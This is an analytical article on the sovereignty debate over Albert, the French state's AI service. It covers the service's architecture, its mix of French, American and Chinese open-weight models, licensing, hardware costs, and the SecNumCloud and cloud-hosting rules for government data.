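# The sovereignty debate over Albert, the French state's AI service

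## What Albert is and what the state means by "sovereign"

Albert is the generative AI service that the French state runs for its own administrations. Ministries and other public bodies use it to add language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, to their own applications. The models summarise files, transcribe meetings, read scanned forms or answer questions from official documents. The state's interministerial digital directorate, DINUM, has developed Albert since 2023 and has called it sovereign from the start. Critics dispute this description because parts of the service come from abroad. For example, DINUM based one early version on a model by the American company Meta.

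DINUM reports to the Prime Minister. It draws up the state's digital strategy, reviews the ministries' larger computing projects before they begin, and runs some shared products, including FranceConnect, which people use to log in to public websites, and Tchap, the civil service's messaging application. Stéphanie Schaer, then its director, told a parliamentary committee of inquiry on 14 April 2026 that DINUM had 250 staff and a budget of about 55 million euros (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 25*, 2026). That is little more than one per cent of the state's yearly digital spending, which she put at 4.2 billion euros. The ministries do their own buying. DINUM can refuse its consent to projects above a threshold, which at the time had just risen from 9 to 15 million euros, and it gives about twenty opinions a year on such projects. Beyond that, its influence has depended largely on offering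 tools that ministries want to use.

### From a model to an access point

The name Albert has covered several things. DINUM first gave it to models it had fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller set of data to suit a task) and to an assistant for public servants. In a press release of 12 December 2023, DINUM's *Intelligence artificielle* (2023), the government presented the assistant as "souverain, libre et ouvert" (sovereign, free and open). It promised personalised answers with visible sources, and a trial in the following months with volunteer advisers at France services, the network of local offices that help people with official paperwork. The release also includes encouraging results from another directorate's programme, in which about 1,000 public servants were using AI to draft replies to online comments and the average reply time was down from seven days to three, but these results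 are not evidence about Albert.

The release does not define "sovereign". Under a heading about strengthening digital sovereignty, the government listed the members of DINUM's AI incubator, including Meta and Google as well as the French companies Mistral, LightOn and OVH. The government evidently saw no contradiction in including the American companies in 2023.

Today the name "Albert" mostly refers to Albert API, an application programming interface, which is a fixed way for one program to request something from another. According to DINUM's page for the service, it lets a public body's software call several AI models from a single access point. Some of the models are proprietary, and others are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their trained parameters and run them on their own machines, under a licence that may carry conditions. Assistant IA, the conversational assistant for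 public servants, is a separate product. *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports that it is one of the tools the government began extending to all state employees on 16 June 2026.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a ministry wants an application to summarise letters from the public. A state employee asks DINUM for access through an online form. According to DINUM's developer guide, *Introduction*, the employee receives credentials by email within 24 hours. The developer then obtains a token, a secret string that identifies the account, and builds it into the application.

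When a civil servant opens a letter and clicks on "summarise", the application sends Albert API a message containing the token, the name of a model, and the text of the letter with an instruction to summarise it. The message uses the same format that OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, uses for its own service, so that programmers can switch software written for OpenAI's models to Albert by changing little more than the address and the token. The shared format would also make it easier for a ministry to leave Albert for another supplier.

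The message reaches a gateway, a program between the applications and the models. DINUM's gateway is OpenGateLLM, open-source software that the French government develops. Its main functions are to check who is calling, spread the load over the available machines and connect to the programs that run the models, according to *OpenGateLLM*, the documentation from DINUM's data department, Etalab. DINUM also sets quotas. In October 2026, the limit for one large general-purpose model was 10 requests a minute for a team that was experimenting and 50 for one in limited production, according to DINUM's list of available models, *Modèles disponibles*.

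Instead of naming a particular model, the application can request "openweight-medium", for example, and get whichever mid-sized model DINUM has assigned to that label. DINUM can then change the model without the ministry having to change its code.

Behind the gateway, a model server, such as the open-source program vLLM, holds the model's parameters in memory and computes the summary a fragment at a time. It runs on graphics processors, chips that carry out many calculations in parallel. These belong to a host, currently Outscale, a subsidiary of the French company Dassault Systèmes. The state's own cloud, Nubo, is to follow. The summary returns through the gateway to the application, which displays it on the civil servant's screen. DINUM commits to keeping no trace of the exchange and sending none of the data onto the internet.

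The request has passed through five layers, and their ownership differs. The operator is a French public body. The gateway software is the state's own, and the government's code catalogue lists Etalab's *OpenGateLLM* under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and modify it. The models come from French, American and Chinese developers. The host is French. The evidence about the chips is only indirect. Outscale announced in September 2026 that it was offering processors from NVIDIA, an American company, in the part of its cloud that holds SecNumCloud, the French cybersecurity agency's qualification for secure hosting, but the announcement concerned its customers in general rather than Albert specifically.

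On 28 September 2026 DINUM reported that Albert was serving more than 70 public projects and handling more than 100,000 requests a week. That is about one request every six seconds, or some 1,400 a week for the average project. This usage is modest beside that of Tchap, which by Schaer's count had over 400,000 regular users in April, but the figures are hard to compare because one person's click may set off several requests and one project may serve a single office or a whole ministry. DINUM was still finalising a version of the service with formal security accreditation for the state's internal data.

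### The operator is about to change

In early December 2026 DINUM still runs Albert. On 1 January 2027 it becomes ARIANE, the state's reference authority for AI and digital technology.

When the Prime Minister announced the new authority on 30 April 2026, the plan was to create it by merging DINUM with the directorate for public transformation, according to a record of the Assemblée nationale. The government dropped the merger within a week. Under the new arrangement, described in a 6 May article in a press review by the ministère de l'Économie (2026), the other directorate would stay separate and take over some of DINUM's work. Schaer left in June, and the government appointed Walter Arnaud to replace her, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Walter Arnaud nommé à la tête de la Dinum*. The decree creating ARIANE followed on 26 November. DINUM confirmed the January date on 3 December in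 its rules on AI for software development, *Doctrine IA n°2* (2026).

The decree also matters to Albert because it gives ARIANE's director a new power, described in *Ariane succède à la DINUM* (2026), an analysis by the IT services firm SFEIR. The director will draw up a list of shared digital services that state bodies must use for the needs they cover. A ministry can request a temporary exemption, giving its reasons, if the shared tool does not meet its requirements for security, confidentiality or availability. It cannot get one on the grounds that a French company offers a better or cheaper product.

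The list did not exist at the end of November, and nobody can yet say whether it will include Albert API. If it does, ministries that have been free to ignore Albert will need a reason not to use it, and the debate over whether it should be called sovereign will concern all of them.

### The definition of February 2026

More than two years after that first press release, the government made its definition precise in a circular from the Prime Minister on public digital purchasing, dated 5 February 2026, which Schaer read out to the committee. The circular defines sovereignty as a nation's capacity to act autonomously in its strategic fields by controlling its technological, operational or regulatory dependencies on non-European actors. The definition covers the whole technological chain: infrastructure, software, services, hosting and hardware.

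The definition uses the French verb *maîtriser*, to master or keep under control. A state can control a dependency without ending it, for instance by having a substitute ready. Only non-European actors count as a risk under this definition, so a German supplier raises no difficulty. The list includes hardware, which covers the chips, but AI models aren't listed separately and have to be counted as software or services.

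Schaer told the deputies that in practice DINUM works with two ideas, immunity from extraterritorial law and replaceability. Extraterritorial law is foreign law that can compel a company to hand over data or stop a service outside the country that passed the law. Schaer said DINUM aims for immunity from such law, and so chooses solutions with the SecNumCloud label for sensitive data. Replaceability means that the state must be able to swap a component of its systems for an alternative, in case a sole supplier has a monopoly or a supplier goes bankrupt. She added that the state needs staff who know enough to judge the choices it makes.

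A service can pass one of these tests and fail another. A French company beyond the reach of any foreign law passes on immunity, but if its product is closed and a ministry cannot get its data and functions out at a reasonable cost, it fails on replaceability (usually called reversibility). An American open-weight model running on a French host's machines does rather well on Schaer's two tests, even though the model is still foreign. Its maker does not receive the citizen's letter and cannot turn the model off, and DINUM can replace it with a different model under the same name.

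The state can replace Albert's models, but the work costs money, and DINUM's technical notes show that some are harder to replace than others. One coding model on DINUM's October list calls outside tools only if the programmer sets a parameter by hand, so an application that worked with its predecessor might need to be fixed. The models that turn documents into numbers for searching are harder to replace. DINUM warns developers not to mix the output of two such models, because the numbers are not comparable. A ministry that had indexed a million documents with the old model would have to index them all again with the new one.

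### Three positions

The disagreement about Albert comes down to which part of the definition one takes to be decisive.

One position is that the state gains control by running open components it can replace. Schaer's testimony is most naturally read this way. She described digital commons, open-source software that public and private contributors maintain together and anyone may reuse, as a central means of control, reversibility and transparency. DINUM's December rules apply the same principle to AI coding tools by requiring that models remain replaceable and that developers be able to keep working without AI.

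Another view is that sovereignty requires French or European suppliers. The government leans this way when it deals with industry. In September 2026 two ministers signed an agreement with the French software and security sector, and DINUM's *Pacte Numérique et IA* lists the conditions for joining, which are a head office and industrial capacity in France and no dependence on extraterritorial rules. David Amiel, one of the two ministers, said on that occasion that AI must not become the new ground of "notre servitude numérique", our digital servitude. Cloud Temple, a French cloud company, argued similarly in testimony to the Assemblée nationale that some digital infrastructure must stay under European control. It sells such infrastructure, but the argument does not depend on who makes it. DINUM leads the work under the September agreement while it serves American and Chinese models through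 Albert, so the state is acting on both positions at once.

The last position is that a service is only as sovereign as its most dependent layer. For Albert, that layer is very probably the chips. At another hearing transcribed by the Assemblée nationale, a speaker said that semiconductors, computers and network equipment are made mostly in the United States and Asia, and that neither France nor Europe has any sovereignty there. Schaer named graphics cards and AI software among the dependencies that ministries had begun to map that April. On this view, a French gateway and a French host are not enough to make Albert sovereign, but the same objection applies to a French company that runs a French model on the same American processors.

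## Foreign open models or French ones

Albert has drawn on both French and foreign models since its first published versions. DINUM lists two conversational models under the Albert name on AgentPublic, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face where French administrations publish models they have fine-tuned. It built one, Guillaume Tell, on OpenHermes 2.5, which derives from Mistral 7B, a small model by the French company Mistral AI. It built the other, Albert Light, on Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

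DINUM then seems to have moved towards Meta's models. The AgentPublic collection also contains a file called "llama3-instruct-guillaumetell", whose name suggests a version of Guillaume Tell rebuilt on Meta's Llama 3. The tax directorate also chose a Meta model, Llama 2, for LLaMandement, its model for summarising parliamentary amendments.

The service no longer offers Llama. The list DINUM published for Albert API in October 2026 has thirteen models: five French, five Chinese and three American. Eight have one of DINUM's general labels, such as "openweight-medium".

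| Label | Task | Model in October 2026 | Planned replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| large | Complex tasks | gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, US) | |
| medium | Moderately complex tasks, images | Mistral Small 3.2 (Mistral, France) | Gemma 4 (Google, US), 1 December |
| small | Simple tasks such as sorting | Ministral 3 8B (Mistral, France) | |
| code | Programming | Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba, China) | DeepSeek V4 Flash (DeepSeek, China), 31 October |
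| ocr | Reading scanned pages | LightOnOCR-2 (LightOn, France) | |
| audio | Transcribing speech | Whisper (OpenAI, US) | |
| embeddings | Turning text into numbers for search | bge-m3 (BAAI, China) | |
| rerank | Sorting search results | bge-reranker-v2-m3 (BAAI, China) | |

DINUM described both replacements as candidates still being tested. If it kept to its schedule, only two of the eight labels point to a French model as of early December, and both models are small.

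Albert has a larger French model, Mistral Medium 3.5, but DINUM reserves it for partner ministries that ask for it and recommends OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to everyone else. Much of the software that ministries build therefore does not use a French model. The government has been stricter about the tools that civil servants use directly. In June 2026, as Imperatrice reported, it barred them from using services like ChatGPT and imposed a French model for their assistant.

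### What a foreign model brings with it

A model's maker decides what data it learns from and how it answers, and hosting the model in France changes neither. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, made this point under oath to the parliamentary inquiry on 12 May 2026. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), he said that without European models, Europe would depend on choices made in the United States and China, and on the resulting biases. Mensch has a commercial interest in this argument because Mistral sells European models, and he was speaking of Europe in general, not of Albert.

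In its own list of models, DINUM warns that DeepSeek V4 Flash, as a non-European model, may censor some of its answers, and advises developers to use it only for writing code. One purpose of the trial was to find out whether this limitation was acceptable in a permanent part of the service.

Restricting the model to code avoids most of the problem, since programmers rarely ask a coding tool about Chinese politics. But Mensch told the deputies that models which write code also choose between software libraries, and that some of their choices are more secure than others. A ministry would have to review the code, as it should with a model from any country.

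Such problems are harder to find in advance when the maker does not publish the training data, because the state can test a model's answers but cannot check what shaped them. This is a good objection to most foreign open-weight models, but it applies to Mistral as well. When the company released its Large 3 model, Liesenfeld (2025) accused it of "open-washing" for publishing the weights but withholding the data. He argued that without the data nobody could properly evaluate the model or test its compliance with the law. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* entry records no information on the pretraining or fine-tuning data. NVIDIA's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B* page likewise lists the collection of the training data as "Undisclosed". Someone who takes this objection seriously should ask for models with documented data, since choosing a French model does not resolve it.

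Language was a better reason to avoid the early Llama models. By Meta's own figures, Llama 2's training text was nearly 90 per cent English and well under 1 per cent French, a weakness in a model that has to explain French housing benefit. Fine-tuning on French documents can repair some of this. Mistral has put more effort into European languages. According to *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026), the training data for its newest large model, Large 4, covers more than 160 languages, including every official language of the European Union. However, the number of languages is little indication of how much French the data contains, and a foreign company can add French to its data too.

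The licence was also a difficulty with Llama. Meta publishes these models under its own "Community" licences, according to the catalogue of Scaleway, a French cloud company. Mistral Large 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss use Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows almost any use. Meta sets the terms of its own licences, and from Llama 3.2 in 2024 it withheld the rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from individuals and companies based in the European Union. This did not affect Albert's Llama versions, which used older, text-only models, but it showed that a developer could exclude Europeans from its next version by changing the licence.

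The licence argument favours the foreign models on Albert's current list. All eight have either Apache 2.0 or the equally permissive MIT licence. The only two models with special terms are French: Mistral Medium 3.5, which has a modified MIT licence, and Mistral's document reader, which is proprietary.

The remaining objection is that the French state has no say over future versions of these models. It cannot require Google to publish another Gemma, Alibaba to include more French law, or OpenAI to release its next model openly. Holding the current weights does not answer this objection, but it does let the state keep running the models it already has.

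### What the state keeps when it holds the weights

A model's weights are a file of numbers, which cannot by itself send data to the model's developer. Scaleway, for example, assures customers that when it runs GLM-5.2, a model by the Chinese company Z.ai, no data leaves its servers and Z.ai receives no usage information. Scaleway has an interest in saying so, but a customer with its own machines can test the claim by disconnecting them from the internet, and the model will still answer.

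A government can cut off access to models that customers reach only through their maker's service. In June 2026 the American government used export controls to make Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, withdraw its two most advanced models, and they stayed unavailable until 1 July, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, an American publication on national security law.

The order caused alarm in Paris. The deputy Xavier Albertini told the government that tools in use throughout Europe had stopped working overnight, and asked which sovereign solutions France could rely on next time. The economy minister, Roland Lescure, called the decision a thunderclap in his reply, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Intelligence artificielle française et européenne*. He predicted that it would backfire on the United States because companies everywhere would learn to do without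 Anthropic, and he promised more investment in French and European AI.

Neither of them mentioned open weights, which would have partly answered Albertini's question. A similar order could stop OpenAI from publishing a successor to gpt-oss, but it could not delete the copy already in a French data centre. This is a large advantage over a closed American model for a service that a ministry relies on every day, and it comes from having the weights on French machines, whatever the nationality of the company that made them.

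The advantage is worth less if the state lacks the machines to run the model, and larger models need more of them. Makers commonly store each parameter in two bytes, so a model of 13 billion parameters, such as the base of Albert Light, takes 26 gigabytes (GB). It fits on a single processor with 80 GB of memory and leaves 54 GB free for processing text. A model of 1,000 billion parameters takes 2,000 GB, or 25 such processors just to hold the parameters.

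Makers can shrink a model's file by storing each parameter less precisely, though this usually lowers quality. Mistral published Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters, in a format that uses about one byte per parameter. According to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, this version runs on a single server with NVIDIA's H200 or B200 processors, and a version with about half a byte per parameter runs on a server with the older H100 or A100. These older servers usually have eight 80 GB processors, or 640 GB of memory in total, which is slightly too little for the one-byte version's roughly 675 GB.

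| Model | Parameters | Weights at two bytes | 80 GB processors at two bytes | At one byte | At half a byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B (Albert Light) | 13 billion | 26 GB | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 4 | 30.7 billion | 61 GB | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 128 billion | 256 GB | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 568 GB | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1,000 billion | 2,000 GB | 25 | 13 | 7 |

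Large 4 is a mixture of experts, a model divided into many parts of which a few work at a time, so it uses only 52 billion of its parameters for each fragment of text. This reduces calculation but saves hardly any memory, because the next fragment may need different parts and the server has to keep them all loaded.

Mensch told the deputies that 10,000 euros a year rents half a graphics processor. At that price, the small model costs about 20,000 euros a year to keep loaded, and Large 4, at two bytes per parameter, costs about 500,000. The larger sum is about one per cent of DINUM's budget, though a service for every ministry would need several copies of the model, and secure hosting may cost more. Most individual ministries would gain little from the right to download a model of that size unless someone like DINUM ran it for them.

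Downloaded models also become outdated. Mistral Small 3.2 dates from June 2025, according to its full name, and DINUM planned to retire it in December 2026, eighteen months later. If every foreign maker stopped publishing weights, Albert would go on working, but at that pace its models would look outdated within a year or two. DINUM can rely on foreign models as long as someone keeps releasing good ones. That is a reasonable bet with suppliers in three countries, but this dependence on new releases is also the best argument for making sure that at least one supplier is European.

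### The French alternative

Mistral is the obvious French candidate. Founded in April 2023, it had 1,000 employees by May 2026 and was spending a billion euros that year on research and development. DINUM is one of its customers. In October 2026 it released the weights of Large 4, which it presents as the best open model developed in the West. Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral AI ouvre les poids de son modèle Large 4* (2026) reports that the model came first among open models worldwide on one independent index of coding agents. Maier, however, called it "Mid-Pack".

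Mistral's open models give the state the same protection as foreign ones, for the same reasons, but its closed models do not. In November 2026, Journal du Net's *OVH, Scaleway, Mistral... Comparatif des inférenceurs souverains d'IA* compared four French companies that run models on demand: Scaleway, OVHcloud, Cloud Temple and Mistral. All four offered Mistral's open models, but only Mistral offered its closed ones. Three offered OpenAI's gpt-oss. A ministry that builds on gpt-oss can therefore switch between French hosts without changing its model, while one that builds on a closed Mistral model has to stay with Mistral or rebuild on another model. The American model thus better meets Schaer's demand for replaceability than Mistral's closed ones.

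In the same comparison, it is hard to find a French company that offers only French models. Cloud Temple, which argued before the Assemblée nationale for keeping some infrastructure under European control, offers Llama, gpt-oss, Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. This does not contradict its argument, which concerned infrastructure, but its customers evidently want foreign models as well.

Mistral AI released Large 3 under Apache 2.0 in December 2025, but within a year it wrote its own licence for Large 4, derived from MIT, with conditions on redistribution and commercial use. These conditions may well be harmless to a ministry that runs the model for its own staff, but the change raises the same worry as Llama did, that a company could alter its terms from one version to the next.

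Foreign ownership is a weaker objection to Mistral than it might seem. The inquiry's rapporteure, Cyrielle Chatelain, asked Mensch whether the Americans could buy the company. He answered that venture capital firms held less than 30 per cent of its capital, that Mistral would gladly have taken European ones but there were none, and that part of the profit would go back to the United States as a result. He said the company turned down offers and intended to list its shares eventually. A stake of less than 30 per cent does not amount to control, but a promise to stay independent would not bind the company after a change of management or a bad year. If Mistral were sold, the state would keep the open weights it had already downloaded but lose its influence over later ones, which would put it in the same position as it is in with Google today.

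The dependence on American chips is much more serious. Mistral trained Large 3 on 3,000 NVIDIA processors and Large 4 on 3,800, the latter in its own European data centres. Mensch told the deputies that Europe could not compete in AI without depending on non-European companies ("évidemment non", or "obviously not"). He asked them to think of sovereignty as leverage rather than isolation, arguing that a country must make and export some digital services to have anything to bargain with. An American ban on selling processors to Europe would affect Mistral's next model before it affected the foreign models that Albert already holds.

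On 11 August 2026, Mistral began to offer other companies' open models on its platform, starting with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, as announced in Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026). Mistral serves the Chinese model unmodified, according to Mistral AI's *Z.ai GLM 5.2* (2026), and by late September it was moving customers to the next version, GLM-5.3, according to its list of updates. Le Recul's *Mistral héberge désormais un modèle chinois*, an article on a small French site, quotes Mistral's technical director, Timothée Lacroix, as saying that GLM-5.2 was an excellent open-weight model and that there was no good reason to exclude it. The article adds that Z.ai has been on an American blacklist since January 2025, which could become awkward for Mistral because it buys its processors from NVIDIA.

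In its announcement, Mistral makes nearly the same case for open weights that DINUM could make for Albert. It argued that customers need to control which models they use and where these run, and that open weights let them inspect a model, adapt it and keep what they build with it. Mistral's terms let customers choose to have their requests processed in Europe or the United States, but even those who choose Europe accept limited transfers to subcontractors outside it. Some data can therefore leave Europe through a French company's hosted service, while DINUM has committed to sending none of the data from Albert's foreign models onto the internet.

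Models labelled French can also rely on foreign technology. Le Recul reports that researchers who compared the published configuration files found that Mistral Large 3 uses the architecture of DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, with fewer and larger experts. Mistral trained its model from scratch rather than copying DeepSeek's, and DeepSeek had published the design for others to use. But anyone drafting a rule that required French models would have to decide whether a Chinese design trained by a French company on American processors qualified.

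The economic argument for French models still stands. Mensch estimated that within three or four years Europe would spend the equivalent of 10 per cent of its payroll on AI, about a trillion euros, and that buying the technology abroad would fund research there. He extrapolated from Mistral's own spending, which is surely higher than a town hall's. The estimate also has little to do with Albert's foreign models, because DINUM pays OpenAI and Google nothing to download their weights. But Europe does need companies that can train good models, in case others stop sharing theirs. The state can help meet that need by giving Mistral work, without removing Gemma from Albert.

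A ministry that needs letters summarised also needs to know which model does it best. Mistral's advertised scores for Large 4 mostly concern programming and cybersecurity, so they would not help it choose. DINUM tries models out on users. It opened Gemma 4 to them on 31 August, three months before Gemma was due to replace Mistral Small, and asked for their opinions. Its list gives no scores from the trial. DINUM tells developers that its recommendations are based on users' experience and carry no guarantee, and that they should still test several models themselves.

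## Cloud rules and where Albert runs

When a foreign model runs on French machines, its maker receives no data, but the owner of the machines can still read it, and a government with authority over that owner may be able to demand it. In June 2025 an executive of Microsoft France told the Senate that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data, stored in the company's French data centres, would never reach the American government without French consent. In a written question of November 2025, *Dépendance de l'État français aux GAFAM pour les services cloud*, the deputy Arnaud Le Gall cited this testimony and asked why administrations did not all use SecNumCloud-qualified hosts. The government replied in January 2026 that they must do so when they entrust their most sensitive data to an outside host, but that they had no such obligation in other cases.

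### From circular to law

The rule began as internal guidance, in a circular of 8 November 2018 that sorted cloud services into circles. The innermost was the state's own cloud, for sensitive data, and the outermost was the ordinary commercial cloud, where providers did not have to be independent of non-European law. DINUM's *Doctrine « cloud au centre » sur l'usage de l'informatique en nuage* (2023) describes two services in the inner circle. The interior ministry runs Pi, which can hold documents marked "Diffusion restreinte", a level of protection below classified secrets. The finance ministry runs Nubo, which the doctrine associates with the SecNumCloud standard.

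In July 2021 the Prime Minister made the cloud the default for new government projects, in a circular called "cloud au centre" (roughly, cloud first). Ministries choose between the state's internal clouds and commercial ones. Under the version of May 2023, a ministry that chooses a commercial cloud needs one with SecNumCloud, or an equivalent European qualification, if two conditions both hold:

1. The data is particularly sensitive. This means legally protected secrets, such as medical records, business secrets and government deliberations, or data that the state needs for essential tasks such as keeping public order.
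2. A breach would be likely to harm public order, public security, people's health and lives, or intellectual property.

The first condition is broad, because the protected secrets include private life. A letter to a ministry about housing benefit may well mention an illness or a divorce. The second condition narrows the rule considerably. A leak of that letter would hurt its writer but would hardly threaten public order, whereas a leak of every police officer's home address might. The ministry makes this judgment with the help of a guide to sensitive data that the government issued in February 2026.

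| Case | Does the ministry need a qualified host? |
|---|---|
| Commercial cloud, both conditions hold | Yes |
| Commercial cloud, sensitive data, but a breach is unlikely to cause the listed harms | No |
| Commercial cloud, other personal data | No, but the host must comply with EU data protection law and resist foreign requests made outside an international agreement |
| Commercial cloud, health data | Only if both conditions hold, but the host must always comply with the law on hosting health data |
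| Project already under way | A minister can grant a temporary exemption, with the Prime Minister's approval |

The exemption can last up to 12 months after an acceptable offer becomes available in France. Under the doctrine, an offer is acceptable if its drawbacks are bearable or the ministry can compensate for them. A reluctant ministry could therefore argue for a long time that the 12 months had not begun.

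A circular is also easy to change, since the next Prime Minister can rewrite it. Parliament made the rule harder to change by putting it in Article 31 of the law of 21 May 2024 on securing and regulating the digital space, the "SREN" law. The article covers the state's administrations, its operators (public agencies with their own management) and some public interest groups (bodies that several partners run together).

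Article 31 needed a decree, which took effect on 17 April 2026, nearly two years after the law, according to the digital legislation tracker Digital Policy Alert (*Decree No. 2026-272 on sensitive data protection in cloud services*). The government had planned the decree for November 2024, according to a table from the Assemblée nationale, and released a draft in January 2025, which Digital Policy Alert also recorded. The final decree names six public interest groups that must comply, including the digital health agency. In August 2026 the Prime Minister issued an order that makes version 3.2 of the SecNumCloud technical standard compulsory for the state's most sensitive data in private clouds, as Boero (2026) reported in *La norme de sécurité SecNumCloud 3.2 devient obligatoire*.

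The February 2026 circular on digital purchasing, whose definition of sovereignty Schaer read to the deputies, repeats the hosting requirement. According to a summary on the legal site Mondaq, the circular ranks sovereignty second among the state's purchasing priorities, behind operational performance. Its definition of sovereignty also includes control of key technologies by French or European actors, which Schaer left out of her two working tests. Those who want Albert to use French models can cite this component. The hosting rule supports their case less, because it depends on the cloud service and the data.

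### What a host must do to qualify

ANSSI, the state's cybersecurity agency, published the current requirements, *Prestataires de services d'informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)*, in March 2022. Under these requirements, a provider can seek the SecNumCloud qualification for computing infrastructure, for a platform on which customers run their own applications, or for finished software. The qualification covers only the chosen service.

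An approved auditor examines the service before the evaluation begins and tries to break in through the interfaces that customers use to administer it. For finished software, the auditor also attacks the users' interface and reads the source code of the security functions. After that, the provider must follow a three-year audit programme with at least one approved audit a year, including checks on a sample of its machines. Any major change to the service requires a further review.

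The provider must store and process customers' data in the European Union and administer the service from there. Support staff may work elsewhere if the provider controls and supervises their access from within the EU.

The clauses on non-European law are new in version 3.2. They deal with the ownership of the provider and with its suppliers:

- The provider must have its registered office, central administration and main establishment in an EU member state.
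- No single non-European company may hold more than 24 per cent of its capital or voting rights, and non-European companies together may hold no more than 39 per cent. They may not have a veto or the right to appoint most of the board.
- A non-European supplier whose services the provider uses must have no technical means of obtaining the customers' data.
- The provider must be able to keep the service going without such a supplier, using its own skills or services available from at least two other companies, unless the supplier is itself qualified.

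The ownership limits would matter to Mistral if it wanted the qualification for its own data centres. Mensch said venture capital firms held less than 30 per cent of the company. Even if all those firms were non-European, other non-European companies could hold a further 9 per cent before Mistral reached the collective limit, provided no single non-European company held more than 24 per cent.

SecNumCloud gives weaker protection against the host itself. ANSSI warns customers that the provider commits by contract not to look at their data, but that they get no strong technical guarantees of this. It advises customers who want more protection to encrypt the data with keys they control. This works well for stored files but badly for a language model, because the model server normally needs a letter in clear text to summarise it. A ministry that uses Albert on a commercial host therefore has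 to trust the host's staff, even if the host has good audits.

### Foreign technology on a qualified host

SecNumCloud qualifies a cloud service, and a model's weights are files stored on it. OpenAI has no part in running gpt-oss on a French host's machines, so the clauses on suppliers don't rule the model out. The same is true of the Chinese models on Albert's list. The clauses would rule out a gateway that forwarded ministries' letters to OpenAI's servers, because OpenAI would then obtain the data.

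This supports DINUM on the legal question. Albert can serve foreign open-weight models and still comply with the cloud rules, as long as its host complies. Using American processors does not disqualify a host either, since Outscale sells access to them inside its qualified cloud. But compliance does not settle the other objections to foreign models, because testing a host's interfaces does not show what a model censors.

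Outscale's qualification as a host does not cover DINUM's own work. ANSSI's *Recommandations pour l'hébergement dans le cloud des systèmes d'information sensibles*, from July 2024, gives the example of a website on a qualified cloud, whose owner still has to fix the site's own flaws. Similarly, DINUM would be responsible if a flaw in Albert's gateway showed one ministry's documents to another, regardless of Outscale's qualification.

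SecNumCloud's supplier clauses also allow a French company to build a cloud with software from Google or Microsoft, provided it keeps the American supplier away from the data and can keep operating without it. Such a cloud is a sensible compromise for those who worry mainly about American courts and agencies, since ministries get mature tools and the host answers to European law. Those who want to build up French industry can object that SecNumCloud serves their purpose poorly, because the licence fees still go to the United States.

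It is also unclear how long such a cloud could run without its American supplier. Cloud software soon becomes dangerous without security updates, whereas an outdated open-weight model still works. The requirement to maintain the service independently is therefore much harder to meet for a host that depends on Google's cloud software than for one that has only downloaded Google's Gemma model.

### Albert on Outscale, and then on Nubo

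On its page for Albert API, DINUM calls the hosting sovereign and promises a move from Outscale to Nubo "bientôt" (soon). DINUM says the gateway can work with several hosts, "y compris SecNumCloud" (including SecNumCloud ones), which suggests that it can also work with hosts that lack the qualification. The page does not specify whether Albert's machines are in the qualified part of Outscale's cloud.

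DINUM had not yet finished the accredited version of Albert meant for the state's internal data, and it does not list which categories of data ministries may or may not send in the meantime. Accreditation, or *homologation*, is a formal decision that a system's remaining risks are acceptable. According to ANSSI, a qualified host makes this decision easier, but the organisation responsible for the system must still examine it as a whole.

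The cloud rules fill part of this gap. A ministry does not need a qualified host to summarise routine correspondence, though it must comply with data protection law, but it probably does need one to summarise police files or medical claims. It would be sensible to keep those records out of Albert until DINUM has completed the accreditation and named the qualified service.

Moving Albert to Nubo would take it outside Article 31, which applies to private providers, because Nubo belongs to the finance ministry. Nubo has no shareholders, and no foreign company could buy it. This makes it a more convincing host than a private provider for a service that the state calls sovereign. The technical standard would still matter, because ANSSI's guidance allows the state's sensitive systems only on qualified clouds, including internal ones.

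The state's internal clouds, Nubo and Pi, may also be the more expensive option. The 2023 doctrine said they had not yet matched specialist companies on cost and performance, but judged them acceptable where security justified their use. Both run on the open-source cloud software OpenStack, and the doctrine requires them to stay on standard technologies so that applications can move elsewhere. Ministries may soon have less choice about where their applications run. SFEIR notes that ARIANE's power to impose shared services from January 2027 extends to infrastructure, which might come to include the internal clouds.

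### Whether ministries followed the circular

Schaer told the parliamentary inquiry in April 2026 that ministries had mostly applied the cloud circular strictly. She said that 99 per cent of central administrations' cloud orders went to French providers. Philippe Latombe, a deputy, replied that ministries had acted only after the rule became law.

Schaer's figure is strong evidence that central administrations were buying little cloud hosting directly from American companies. It is weaker evidence that they followed the circular, because a French provider is not necessarily a qualified one, and a count of orders can omit systems that a ministry set up years ago. The figure excludes the operators, which Article 31 also covers.

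The dates partly support Latombe. The circular had applied to ministries for almost three years before Parliament passed the law, and a report of the Assemblée nationale, written while the decree was still pending, treated the rule as not yet fully effective. But Schaer gave her figure three days before the decree took effect, so the decree cannot have caused it. The law might have, if ministries acted in anticipation of the decree. Showing whether the share of French providers rose before or after May 2024 would require yearly figures going back to 2021, not just a single percentage from 2026.

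### The assistant's unnamed host

Less is publicly known about where Assistant IA is hosted than about where Albert API is. On 14 July 2026, the deputy Antoine Valentin noted in a written question, *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, that the government had announced a "sovereign" assistant for all public servants without publicly naming its host. He asked where the assistant would run, whether the infrastructure had SecNumCloud qualification, and whether the government thought a tool on non-sovereign infrastructure could be called sovereign. The government had not published an answer by 21 July.

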